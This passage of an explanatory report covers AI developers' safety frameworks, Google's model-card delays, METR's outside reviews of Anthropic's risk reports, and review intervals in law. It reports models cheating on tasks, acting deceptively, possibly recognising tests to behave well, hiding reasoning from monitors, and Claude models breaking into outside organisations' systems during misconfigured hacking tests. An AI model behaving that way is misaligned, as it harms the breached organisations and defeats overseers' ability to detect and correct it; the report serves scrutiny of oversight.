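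If the model has reached a critical or tracked level, staff develop safeguards, test how easily people could get around them, and assess the remaining risk. For a critical level, they also write a safety case. The governance function must then accept the remaining risk before the model goes to outside users, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only gives advice. After release, any material change to the safety case must go back to the governance function.

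Approval requires an "acceptable" level of risk, which leaves a lot to judgement. When assessing misuse, staff may consider whether other companies' models offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. If they do, a release can be easier to approve, as at OpenAI.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026. According to the safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, was "approaching" the critical levels for hacking and biological weapons and the tracked level for evading oversight. The framework requires a safety case for a model that has reached a critical level, not for one that is approaching it. Google reported adding safeguards anyway, but whether it describes a model as approaching a critical level or having reached it can determine what the governance function has to see.

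### Four versions in under two years

Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework, the latest from April 2026.

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | Set the first critical levels, for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | Recommended security levels for the thresholds; made the procedure for approving safeguards more consistent; addressed models that deceive their developers |
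| 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | Added a critical level for harmful manipulation; refined the risk assessment |
| 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | Added tracked levels; raised the recommended security for misuse risks; combined misalignment with AI research; added a short section on governance |

Google DeepMind (2024) called the first version exploratory and aimed to have it fully in place by early 2025. Version 3.1 contains a firmer promise about reviews. Google will review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that staff aren't following it properly. So far, each new version has appeared seven to nine months after the last.

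Google's yearly review must cover its compliance with the framework as well as the framework's wording, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must review the results. This is more demanding than OpenAI's promise of a yearly review. But Google doesn't promise to publish the results, whereas Anthropic published the review of its first year.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the GovAI team, assesses the latest revision. It welcomes the stronger security against insiders and praises the tracked levels for requiring action before a risk becomes severe. It also notes that Google published this version without a press release, though the first three versions had one. Its harshest criticism is of the new governance section, where Google says that it has allocated responsibilities and has procedures for escalating concerns, but doesn't say who can block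 a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### The missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and labelled it experimental. It didn't publish a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities, limitations and safety tests, until mid-April.

On April 2 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release, through both assurance evaluations and the developers' own checks, and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published the model card, and Fortune (2025) argued that releasing a model to the public without safety information appeared to break the company's promises. Google had promised transparency to the US government and to international bodies. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, it had also promised to disclose its models' capabilities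 and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments and their results.

Google replied that the release was experimental. It is reasonable to treat such a release differently, because developers may change an unfinished model after seeing how people use it, and a long report could soon be out of date. But a short, dated card could have covered the version people were using, and those people faced whatever risks the model posed, whether or not Google considered it finished.

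Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called the card meagre and worrisome, and that Google said it would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might then publish no separate results for versions adapted to tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, even though adapting a model can change its behaviour markedly.

By May 9 the model's label had changed from experimental to preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) called it Google's "most advanced model for complex tasks" but said the detailed technical report would come only after the 2.5 series was "generally available". Google could therefore promote a model as its best while it was still labelled a preview, before publishing the fullest account of its safety.

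The critics had a strong case that Google violated the spirit of its promises. It is less clear that Google broke their exact terms, because the promises set no deadline for disclosure and only a few weeks had passed. The dispute also doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests. The company said it had done them, but outsiders didn't have the evidence they needed to judge that claim.

Like Google, OpenAI relied on a label that spring when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model".

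### How the stage decides the review

The framework also applies different rules at different stages of a model's life. Most of its categories, though not "experimental", depend on who can use the model and what they use it for. The table lists the rules in version 3.1.

| Stage or use | What the framework requires |
|---|---|
| Further training, or ordinary use by Google staff | Adequate protection against theft once the model reaches a threshold, but no approval of its other safeguards |
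| High-risk use by staff, such as automating AI research | Approval of the remaining risk if the model has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment |
| Small, private release to chosen outsiders | Staff may skip the capability assessment if the governance function would accept the risk even from a model that had reached a threshold |
| First wider release of a new frontier model | A full capability assessment, and approval of the remaining risk if the model has reached a threshold |
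| Release of a later version | Another full assessment if new abilities could undermine the earlier case for safety |

A public release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro wouldn't qualify for the exception for small, private releases, whatever Google called it. The exception is sensible, since twenty trusted testers can do less damage than millions of users. But Google doesn't say how many users a small release may have, so whether a release counts as small depends largely on who classifies it.

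The rule for later versions is better than Larkfield's original promise, which didn't cover updates. Google's staff typically check for new abilities after each further round of training. They might still miss the effect of adding a tool such as a web browser, which needs no training, unless they had already tested the model with similar tools.

The gap before release is more worrying. Google might classify a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack as further development rather than high-risk use by staff. In that case, its framework wouldn't require anyone to approve any safeguards except those against theft. Google monitors its agents, but the framework's main approval could come too late.

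### What Google publishes now

Google now publishes much more about its leading models. In November 2025 it issued a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), released alongside the report, contained more information than earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the cards for its current models, with the date each was published or last updated.

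Google first released Argon only to trusted cybersecurity specialists because it worried that others would misuse the model's hacking abilities, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. In this case the restricted label reflected a real limit on access. The model card is dated October 13, the same day that Dragan and Popa (2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

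Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages and accompanies a 14-page card. It covers independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, and also examines how far AI has taken over the company's own research. Google was automating some parts of this work but found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole.

The extra length is useful, and publication at least lets readers criticise the report, but a longer report doesn't always make the evidence easier to judge. Thezvi praised Google for publishing so much, but complained that he often couldn't tell what a score meant and that Google switched between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead.

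### Decisions that outsiders can't check

Nobody outside Google can check most of what the councils decide. As far as is publicly known, neither council publishes its agendas, votes or minutes, or a count of the projects it has questioned. Outsiders can't tell whether either council has ever stopped a release or been overruled by executives, or confirm which body accepted the remaining risk for a particular Gemini model. Even when Google DeepMind published a safety case in connection with Gemini 2.5, its public documents left it unclear whether anyone had used the safety case to decide on the release or had written it only as research.

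The councils' independence also depends on the people who prepare their evidence. In late August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. According to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), the team assesses Gemini for risks that include chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Some people inside Google feared that the move would make the team less independent and worse at finding dangers in new models.

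The move could help, because the assessors would no longer work for the division that builds the models. But a department that represents Google to governments has its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings. It may also hear about problems later than staff who work beside the researchers. Having the assessors report independently to Alphabet's board would avoid both conflicts of interest, though they would still need direct access to the models.

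Google could disclose more about the councils without revealing trade secrets. Stanford's panel reported how many proposals it had reviewed and how many it had sent back, and DeepMind once let the outside reviewers of its health business publish whatever they found. If Google published a yearly count of the models each council had reviewed, delayed or rejected, outsiders could see whether the reviews ever change a decision.

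## Anthropic's risk reports: inside and outside reviews of the same documents

Anthropic has been more open than Google, which publishes long safety reports on its models but almost nothing about what its own reviewers thought of those reports. Between August 2025 and May 2026, METR reviewed three documents about the risks of Claude that Anthropic's staff had also reviewed, and METR published its criticisms each time. These reviews allow a fairly direct comparison between reviewers inside and outside a company, although they weren't a controlled experiment.

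### From draft to publication

A small group drafts each risk report. They describe what a model can do, how it behaves in tests and which safeguards apply to it, and then argue how much risk remains. Four people wrote the first report, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues introduced in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

The draft goes to the Alignment Stress-Testing team, employees who look for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments. The team's leader explains in *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that the Responsible Scaling Policy calls for internal review. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the decisions that a report is meant to justify, and in some cases the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report itself.

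Anthropic then removes some text from the public version. It says this text either could help people misuse a model or is commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify publishing it. In the report on its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic said the Stress-Testing team could still read the redacted passages.

The policy requires an outside review only in some circumstances, but the trustees can ask for one in other cases. METR's three reviews were pilots that METR and Anthropic used to work out how such a review should run.

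METR sorts its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion. A significant issue casts real doubt on one of the claims but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably overturn the conclusion. METR marked no issue as critical in any of the three documents, although it came close to doing so in the last one.

### Two reviews of the pilot report

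Anthropic published the pilot report on October 28, 2025, as practice for a duty it expected to have under its policy. The subject was sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own will do something that contributes to a later catastrophe. A model might hide a weakness in some code for a future model to exploit, for example, or deliberately do poor work on safety research. Anthropic examined nine such routes for Claude Opus 4 and judged the overall risk very low but not negligible. It relied on three claims:

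- Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

The table's comparison of the two reviews draws on METR's own account, on Bowman and colleagues, and on *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project.

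| | Alignment Stress-Testing team | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | A non-profit with no financial ties to Anthropic at the time |
| Evidence | Everything the report's authors had | The unredacted report, the internal team's draft review, selected internal data, and answers from staff |
| Work | Checked the facts, reanalysed many results and wrote a critique | Checked the argument and the redactions, and asked for missing information |
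| Criticism | Disagreed with some of the framing and doubted some arguments and evidence | Three significant and nine minor issues in the final version |
| Conclusion | Agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk | Agreed with Anthropic's estimate of the risk |

The two teams' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR read the internal team's draft near the start of its own work. METR may have accepted some points because the internal team had already checked them, or looked less carefully where that team saw no problem. The comparison would have been more reliable if neither team had seen the other's review until both were finished.

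METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raises three significant issues. Anthropic had argued that a model with a hidden motive would need to reason about it in writing, where monitors could catch it. METR replied that a model might deceive people by habit, without written reasoning, if training had rewarded it for keeping quiet. The second issue was that, for the same reason, Opus 4 might recognise a test and behave well without writing that it had noticed. Third, Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, such as poisoning a future model's training data, which might be quite easy if nobody took precautions.

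METR also disputed some smaller pieces of evidence. Opus 4 was easy to trick into breaking its rules, and Anthropic had counted this as a sign that the model couldn't carry out complicated plans. METR considered the two almost unrelated, since a model that is easy to trick may still be able to carry out such plans.

### What Anthropic found when METR asked

The pilot's most valuable result came from a question about training. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. If training punishes a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

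METR therefore gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that the model had never received a penalty for writing about deception or other bad behaviour. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic (2025) admits that its training "did apply some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information.

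Anthropic attributed the mistake to internal miscommunication, which it said had become clear only because of METR's questions. The Stress-Testing team had access to the same information as the report's authors but evidently didn't catch the mistake. Insiders may not think to question a common belief about how their company trains its models. Questions from an outsider who doesn't share that belief require someone to check it.

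Anthropic had already moved away from this kind of pressure in two newer models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it said the work with METR had sped up some of its changes. Bowman and colleagues say the two reviews together led Anthropic to substantially revise its view of how a model could cause harm.

METR's other requests led to smaller changes. It asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, because readers needed this to judge how much the model's abilities might have improved. Anthropic agreed to describe what it had shared. METR's final version listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in its first draft. Some of the final issues were new, so these totals slightly understate the revisions.

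### How much METR could verify

METR tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's beliefs broadly matched the company's answers. One interview could expose a lie about something every engineer knows, but not a false statement about work the interviewee never saw.

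METR had to assume good faith for much of the rest. For instance, it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of computing power, and it acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer determined to game the review. The correction about training pressure came from Anthropic's staff, who could have repeated their first answer without METR finding out.

The review was also slow. METR received the draft on August 20 and finished ten weeks later. By then Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which the report did not cover. The delay mattered little for a practice run on a model already in public use, but a ten-week review would be hard to fit between the end of a model's training and its release.

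### Opus 4.6 and the limits of rewriting

METR's second review was faster. Anthropic sent it a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 on February 11, 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report within a week, and METR (2026) published its reviews of both versions on March 12. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it called several of the supporting claims weak.

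One of the two main objections in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerned the alignment assessment, which tests a model for goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios, including traps that offered the model a chance to misbehave. A model may behave well only because it recognises the trap, and Anthropic hadn't investigated in depth how often this happened or how it affected the results.

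METR also knew of bad behaviour that the assessment hadn't caught. While measuring Opus 4.6's abilities, it found that the model cheated in 19 runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its equipment and its method of detecting cheating in between. On a separate set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. It had also behaved deceptively in another group's simulation of a vending machine business, though it sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. None of this behaviour was close to catastrophic, but an assessment that missed it might also miss more serious faults.

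The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. Its case rested mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. At first, three had thought this likely within three months and two had thought it already possible, but all five changed their minds after Anthropic contacted them. METR worried that the contact might have pressured them.

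METR asked more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers reassured it. For example, Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power, and the scan had failed on 4% of them. When METR learned that people had looked over those tasks, it downgraded its objection from significant to minor. In another answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

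After Anthropic's revisions, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues from its review. Most were gaps in the argument that Anthropic could fix by explaining a step or narrowing a claim. For instance, METR had complained that Anthropic considered only one stage of training as a source of bad goals and hadn't specified which abilities a model would need for sabotage.

METR maintained both main objections in its review of the new version. It remained uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding its goals from the assessment. Anthropic would have needed new experiments to settle that, such as training a copy of the model to conceal its reasoning and measuring how well it could. It could not have finished such experiments in the week between METR's draft and its own revision.

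METR recommended that people read its review of the original version. That was a good decision, because a reviewer who publishes only an assessment of the corrected version makes the company's first attempt look better than it was. Readers can compare the two reviews to see which faults an outsider had to point out.

Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. Under a non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for confidential material, and METR reworded one minor issue as a result. During the pilot, Anthropic could also veto the review, but it didn't. It let METR tell people throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice. METR wants to limit Anthropic's future control to redactions.

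### The staff survey, looked at again

METR's third review examined the survey again. One section of Anthropic's wider February 2026 risk report dealt with the danger of AI automating scientific research. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research, and because AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic again relied mainly on the survey, since the model now passed most of the tests the company had once used to rule out such abilities.

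This time METR saw the questions. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults:

- The most reassuring answer available was that the model had less than a 50% chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months.
- Anthropic titled the survey after the safety level it hoped to rule out, and described the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see".
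- It followed up with the employees who gave worrying answers, but not with those who gave reassuring ones.
- Only 16 people took part, and METR's earlier research suggests that people judge AI's effect on their own work poorly.

The first fault is the most serious. Suppose all 16 employees had privately put the chance of the model crossing the threshold within three months at 40%. Each would have chosen the lowest option, and Anthropic could have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

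The selective follow-up could also bias the result. Some of the five employees may have misread the question, as Anthropic believed. But other respondents may have misread it in the opposite direction, and Anthropic had no reason to contact them. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure in them, so it treated the follow-up as a minor issue.

METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic believed this person had been "clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. It then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't answer. METR called this a significant issue.

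Miscounting one answer out of 16 hardly changes what we can learn from the survey. The error matters more as a sign of how carefully people had checked the report's main evidence. It was still in the published text when METR began its review, even though the report had already been reviewed internally. METR had also missed it in March, when it rated the presentation of the evidence on the model's abilities as sufficient. It found the miscount only when it spent seven weeks on a single section and asked to see the survey. An outside reviewer who covers an entire report quickly may be no better at finding such mistakes than an internal one.

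Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument. AI systems might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. This partial automation could speed up AI research enough to create the same dangers as full automation. Anthropic had also given no explicit reason to believe that AI research would be automated before, say, research on biological weapons.

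### Right for reasons outside the report

In May 2026 METR published its finding that the section's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR still accepted the conclusion, because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated an important scientific field. With only Anthropic's original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low.

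This is reassuring about whether Opus 4.6 was dangerous, but more worrying about whether the review process works. Anthropic most needed the evidence from months of uneventful public use when it was deciding whether to release the model, but that evidence didn't exist yet. It would never exist for a model that the company kept for its own staff.

METR had used similar reasoning in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers are right to use all the evidence they have, but if they accept a weak argument because things have since turned out well, the company has less reason to write a better one before its next release. METR partly avoided this problem by judging the argument and the conclusion separately.

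### August 2026: a bigger report with no request from the Trust

Anthropic published its next full risk report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to July 15. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also disclosed it had run chats with contractors for eleven months without its filters against biological weapons requests.

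The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of this report but hadn't, as thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He thought the trustees should at least ask for one next time. There was a strong case for asking this time. The report covered Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic intended Model 2 only for internal use, so public use would never produce the kind of evidence that had reassured METR about Opus 4.6.

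The trustees may have had good reasons. They had held this power only since April, and a thorough review of 186 pages could easily have taken until the next report was due. But the policy also allowed them to request a review of only part of the report, and METR's work on the staff survey suggests that a narrow review can find more than a broad one.

Anthropic still disclosed a good deal without an outside reviewer. Thezvi was at first sceptical of the reports but came to value them because the company had volunteered alarming facts. He notes, for example, that training had again exposed a model's written reasoning to grading, the problem METR had uncovered through its questions a year earlier. Anthropic also included a review of the document by Claude, which raised one of thezvi's own concerns about whether the tests could be trusted. But his favourable view depended on the company having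 left out nothing worse, which no outsider had checked.

### The incident that the first search missed

Anthropic's case that it would notice a misbehaving model relied partly on its monitoring. In the summer of 2026, it found that it had missed several break-ins by Claude models. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that the models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

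The models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards against hacking. They were supposed to have no internet access, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that a test environment run by another company was misconfigured. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model might have been able to reach the internet. It used AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

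Anthropic (2026) states that the first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff identified this set in August "while assembling transcripts to share with METR", scanned it, and found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. The session ended only when the model reached its limit on how much text it could process, Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports. Anthropic disclosed the incident on September 9. Its further analysis found no other case as serious, according to SecurityWeek (2026).

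The January break-in happened weeks before METR began to review the sabotage report on the same model. Nobody had noticed it, so neither Anthropic nor METR could have taken it into account. The break-in didn't contradict METR's remark about weeks of use without a major incident, which was about public use. But both organisations would surely have wanted to discuss a real intrusion in a report on whether the model might take harmful actions by itself. In its review of the pilot, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into finding and recording incidents, so that a claim to have seen nothing worrying would be more convincing.

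Anthropic's staff found the fourth incident themselves while preparing for METR's review. Similarly, in 2025 an outside request led staff to check what they thought they already knew about the pressure on written reasoning. Much of the benefit of outside review may come from prompting internal checks like these. That benefit depends on what reviewers ask for. If the reviewer had asked only for a summary of the three known incidents, staff probably wouldn't have collected the transcripts again.

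Thezvi was more critical. Anthropic had argued in its August report that its automated monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour by a model, yet it overlooked the first three break-ins until a scandal at another company prompted it to look. The criticism is fair for these tests. Anthropic may watch its staff's everyday use of Claude more closely, but even there METR found in early 2026 that the company was monitoring only about 10% of the use of Claude Code, its programming tool.

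### A broader investigation

METR's work on the incidents is much closer to an external audit than the three earlier reviews were. In those, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR looked for weaknesses in it. Here METR could look for events that Anthropic hadn't mentioned. Under an initial eight-week agreement, it would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. The two sides could agree to extend it.

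This kind of access helps the public only if the findings are published. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress asked Anthropic to commit to publishing "METR's findings in full", along with a complete timeline. They pointed out that OpenAI had already published a full technical report on its own incident.

### The yearly check of procedure

Since version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, Anthropic has also said it will have a third party check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer would check whether staff carried out the required assessments and whether the right people approved them, but not whether the resulting decisions were wise.

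This is narrower than METR's work on the risk reports, and it would catch different faults. An assessor could confirm that Anthropic had produced a report on time and sent it for internal review without having reason to object that the lowest answer in a survey was "less than 50%". At Larkfield, an assessor would have found that the managers followed the rule about new models exactly, while a reviewer of the argument for safety might have asked whether the test results still applied once the model had a web browser.

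An advantage of checking procedure is that the results are hard to dispute. Two experts can disagree about whether a model can hide its goals, but they should agree on whether an assessment was three days late. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of any such check or named anyone who has carried one out. The most detailed public account of how well the company has followed its own procedures still seems to be its own list of four shortfalls from the policy's first year.

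## How often to review: intervals, triggers and maturity

The first of the four shortfalls Anthropic listed was that staff finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. Anthropic responded by doubling the interval to six months. Whether this improved its reviews depends on how fast models change between tests and how much rushing lowers the quality of the tests.

A developer needs to review its systems more often than the policy that governs them. An engineer can give a system new capabilities in an afternoon by connecting it to a new tool. A policy usually goes out of date more slowly, and the people who follow it need it to stay stable long enough to plan around it.

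A date is the simplest review trigger, but developers usually combine it with events, such as a rise in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) or first use by staff. A scheduled review happens even if nobody is paying attention, but it may come months after the system changed. An event can trigger a review at the right moment if somebody notices it and agrees that it counts. At Larkfield, the engineers knew about the web browser but didn't think it counted as a trigger.

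### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to test its models every three months. In the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says this schedule "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing" and over improving their methods. Staff missed a deadline by three days and used the extra time to work on elicitation, which means using good prompts, suitable tools and extra training to get a model's best performance in a test. Anthropic believed the delay had produced better tests, and extended the interval to avoid "rushed elicitation".

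From October 2024, a full assessment was due when a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had risen fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements made after the main training had accumulated.

The two limits dealt with different kinds of change. A larger training run raises effective compute, but better prompts, fine-tuning and tools can make a model more useful without raising effective compute much. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the 2025 version of the policy, in which Anthropic explained that it counted these improvements in calendar time, with a limit of six months, because it had no way yet to measure their effect.

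Staff began with a quicker check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. If it wasn't, they didn't have to test further, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment.

The six-month limit probably mattered more than the fourfold one. In Anthropic's illustration of normal progress, effective compute rises ninefold in a year, so a fourfold rise takes between seven and eight months. The six-month date would therefore come first unless progress sped up or the company trained one unusually large model. The scheduled date would also come first for Naver, a South Korean internet company that aims to evaluate its systems every quarter for the risk of losing control of them, and sooner if their performance has risen sixfold. If performance kept pace with effective compute in Anthropic's illustration, a sixfold rise would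 take almost ten months.

Anthropic's reason for the longer interval is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one company's assessment of its own tests over one year. Anthropic also benefited from the change, since fewer assessments meant less work and fewer chances to discover that a model needed expensive safeguards. It could instead have hired more testers, or kept a small quarterly test and done the thorough one twice a year. The changelog doesn't compare hurried and careful tests on the same model. Such a comparison would have shown how much the extra time helped.

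### The present schedule

Since February 2026, Anthropic has based its review schedule on risk reports, which it must publish every three to six months. The first two full reports came out in February and August, close to the six-month limit. Each report covers Anthropic's public models and any models used internally that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. An internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement always counts as meeting this threshold. Since July 2026, a report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that Anthropic doesn't have to add recent changes at short notice.

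Anthropic can't always wait for its next report to analyse a model's risks. When it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has analysed in public, it must publish a separate analysis. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

The 30 days run from the decision, not from the day staff start using the model. Staff could use it for weeks before anybody concluded that it was riskier than its predecessors, and the company wouldn't have missed a deadline. A limit that ran from the first large-scale internal use would be harder to put off. Anthropic partly makes up for this by requiring each risk report to cover the decisions to use such models internally since the last report, and to discuss whether those decisions still seem reasonable given what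 the company has learned.

### What California and the EU ask for

Anthropic can lengthen its own review intervals by board vote, but it can't change those set by law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of Senate Bill 53 on safety policies, sets minimum intervals for large developers. The European Union's equivalent is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may sign as a way to comply with the AI Act. The table lists the main duties under each. The source for California's incident deadlines is the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

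| Duty | California | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Review the safety policy | At least once a year | At least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to think the policy or compliance with it has become inadequate |
| Disclose changes to the policy | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Give the EU's AI Office the new text within five business days |
| Report on a model | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | By release, then at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with exceptions |
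| Keep assessing risks | Send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Run lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life, and a full assessment before release and whenever the report on the model needs an update |
| Report a serious incident | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 2 to 15 days of learning that the model was involved, depending on the harm |

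California's three-month interval is the shortest regular one in the table, but a developer can replace it by telling the state in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule. A legislative analysis from the California Assembly describes the summaries as confidential, so outsiders won't see them under either schedule. The developer also explains in its own policy how it decides whether a model has been "substantially modified" and therefore needs a new public report. A company that defined this term as carelessly as Larkfield defined "new model" could comply with the law and still miss an important update.

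The EU Code has a much fuller list of events that require an update. A developer must update its report on a model if further training, extra tools or more computing power at the time of use have materially changed what the model can do. It must also update the report if a serious incident or near miss, involving either its own model or a similar one, materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable. Anthropic's search of its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack illustrates why other companies' incidents belong on the list. When the developer makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

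The Code's six-month rule has three exceptions. A developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed since the last report, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one the developer has already shown to be safe. The first exception is sensible if the model really is the same, but the developer has to know that its abilities and tendencies haven't changed. Without some testing, the developer may only be assuming so.

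Incident deadlines have a different weakness, which is that they start only when the developer learns of its model's involvement. From that day, the EU Code allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, so a five-day deadline would have expired on July 25, two weeks after the agents broke in. A shorter deadline can speed up the report and the review that follows, but developers need monitoring to discover incidents sooner.

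### How much can change between two reviews

If some measure of a model's capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T/d*) between reviews *T* months apart. Anthropic's illustration of a ninefold gain in a year corresponds to a doubling time of about 3.8 months, so four months is a reasonable value to try. The table compares it with a doubling time of eight months.

| Months between reviews | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if capability doubles every 8 months |
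|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 3 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 8 times | 2.8 times |

If capability doubles every four months, it can grow eightfold between yearly reviews. Moving from yearly to half-yearly reviews reduces that growth much more than moving from half-yearly to quarterly ones. To limit growth between reviews to a factor of *F*, a developer needs to review every *d* × log₂*F* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months. To keep growth to a doubling, it must review once every doubling time, and if the doubling time shortens, the interval must shorten in proportion. A fixed interval in a policy or a law therefore becomes less protective as progress accelerates.

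The time a review takes also adds to the age of the evidence. If each review lasts *L* months, the company relies on the old evidence until *T* + *L* months after the last review began. METR's first review of an Anthropic report took ten weeks. If every quarterly review took that long, the evidence would be more than five months old before it was replaced, and capability could have grown by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.7.

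### What the calculation leaves out

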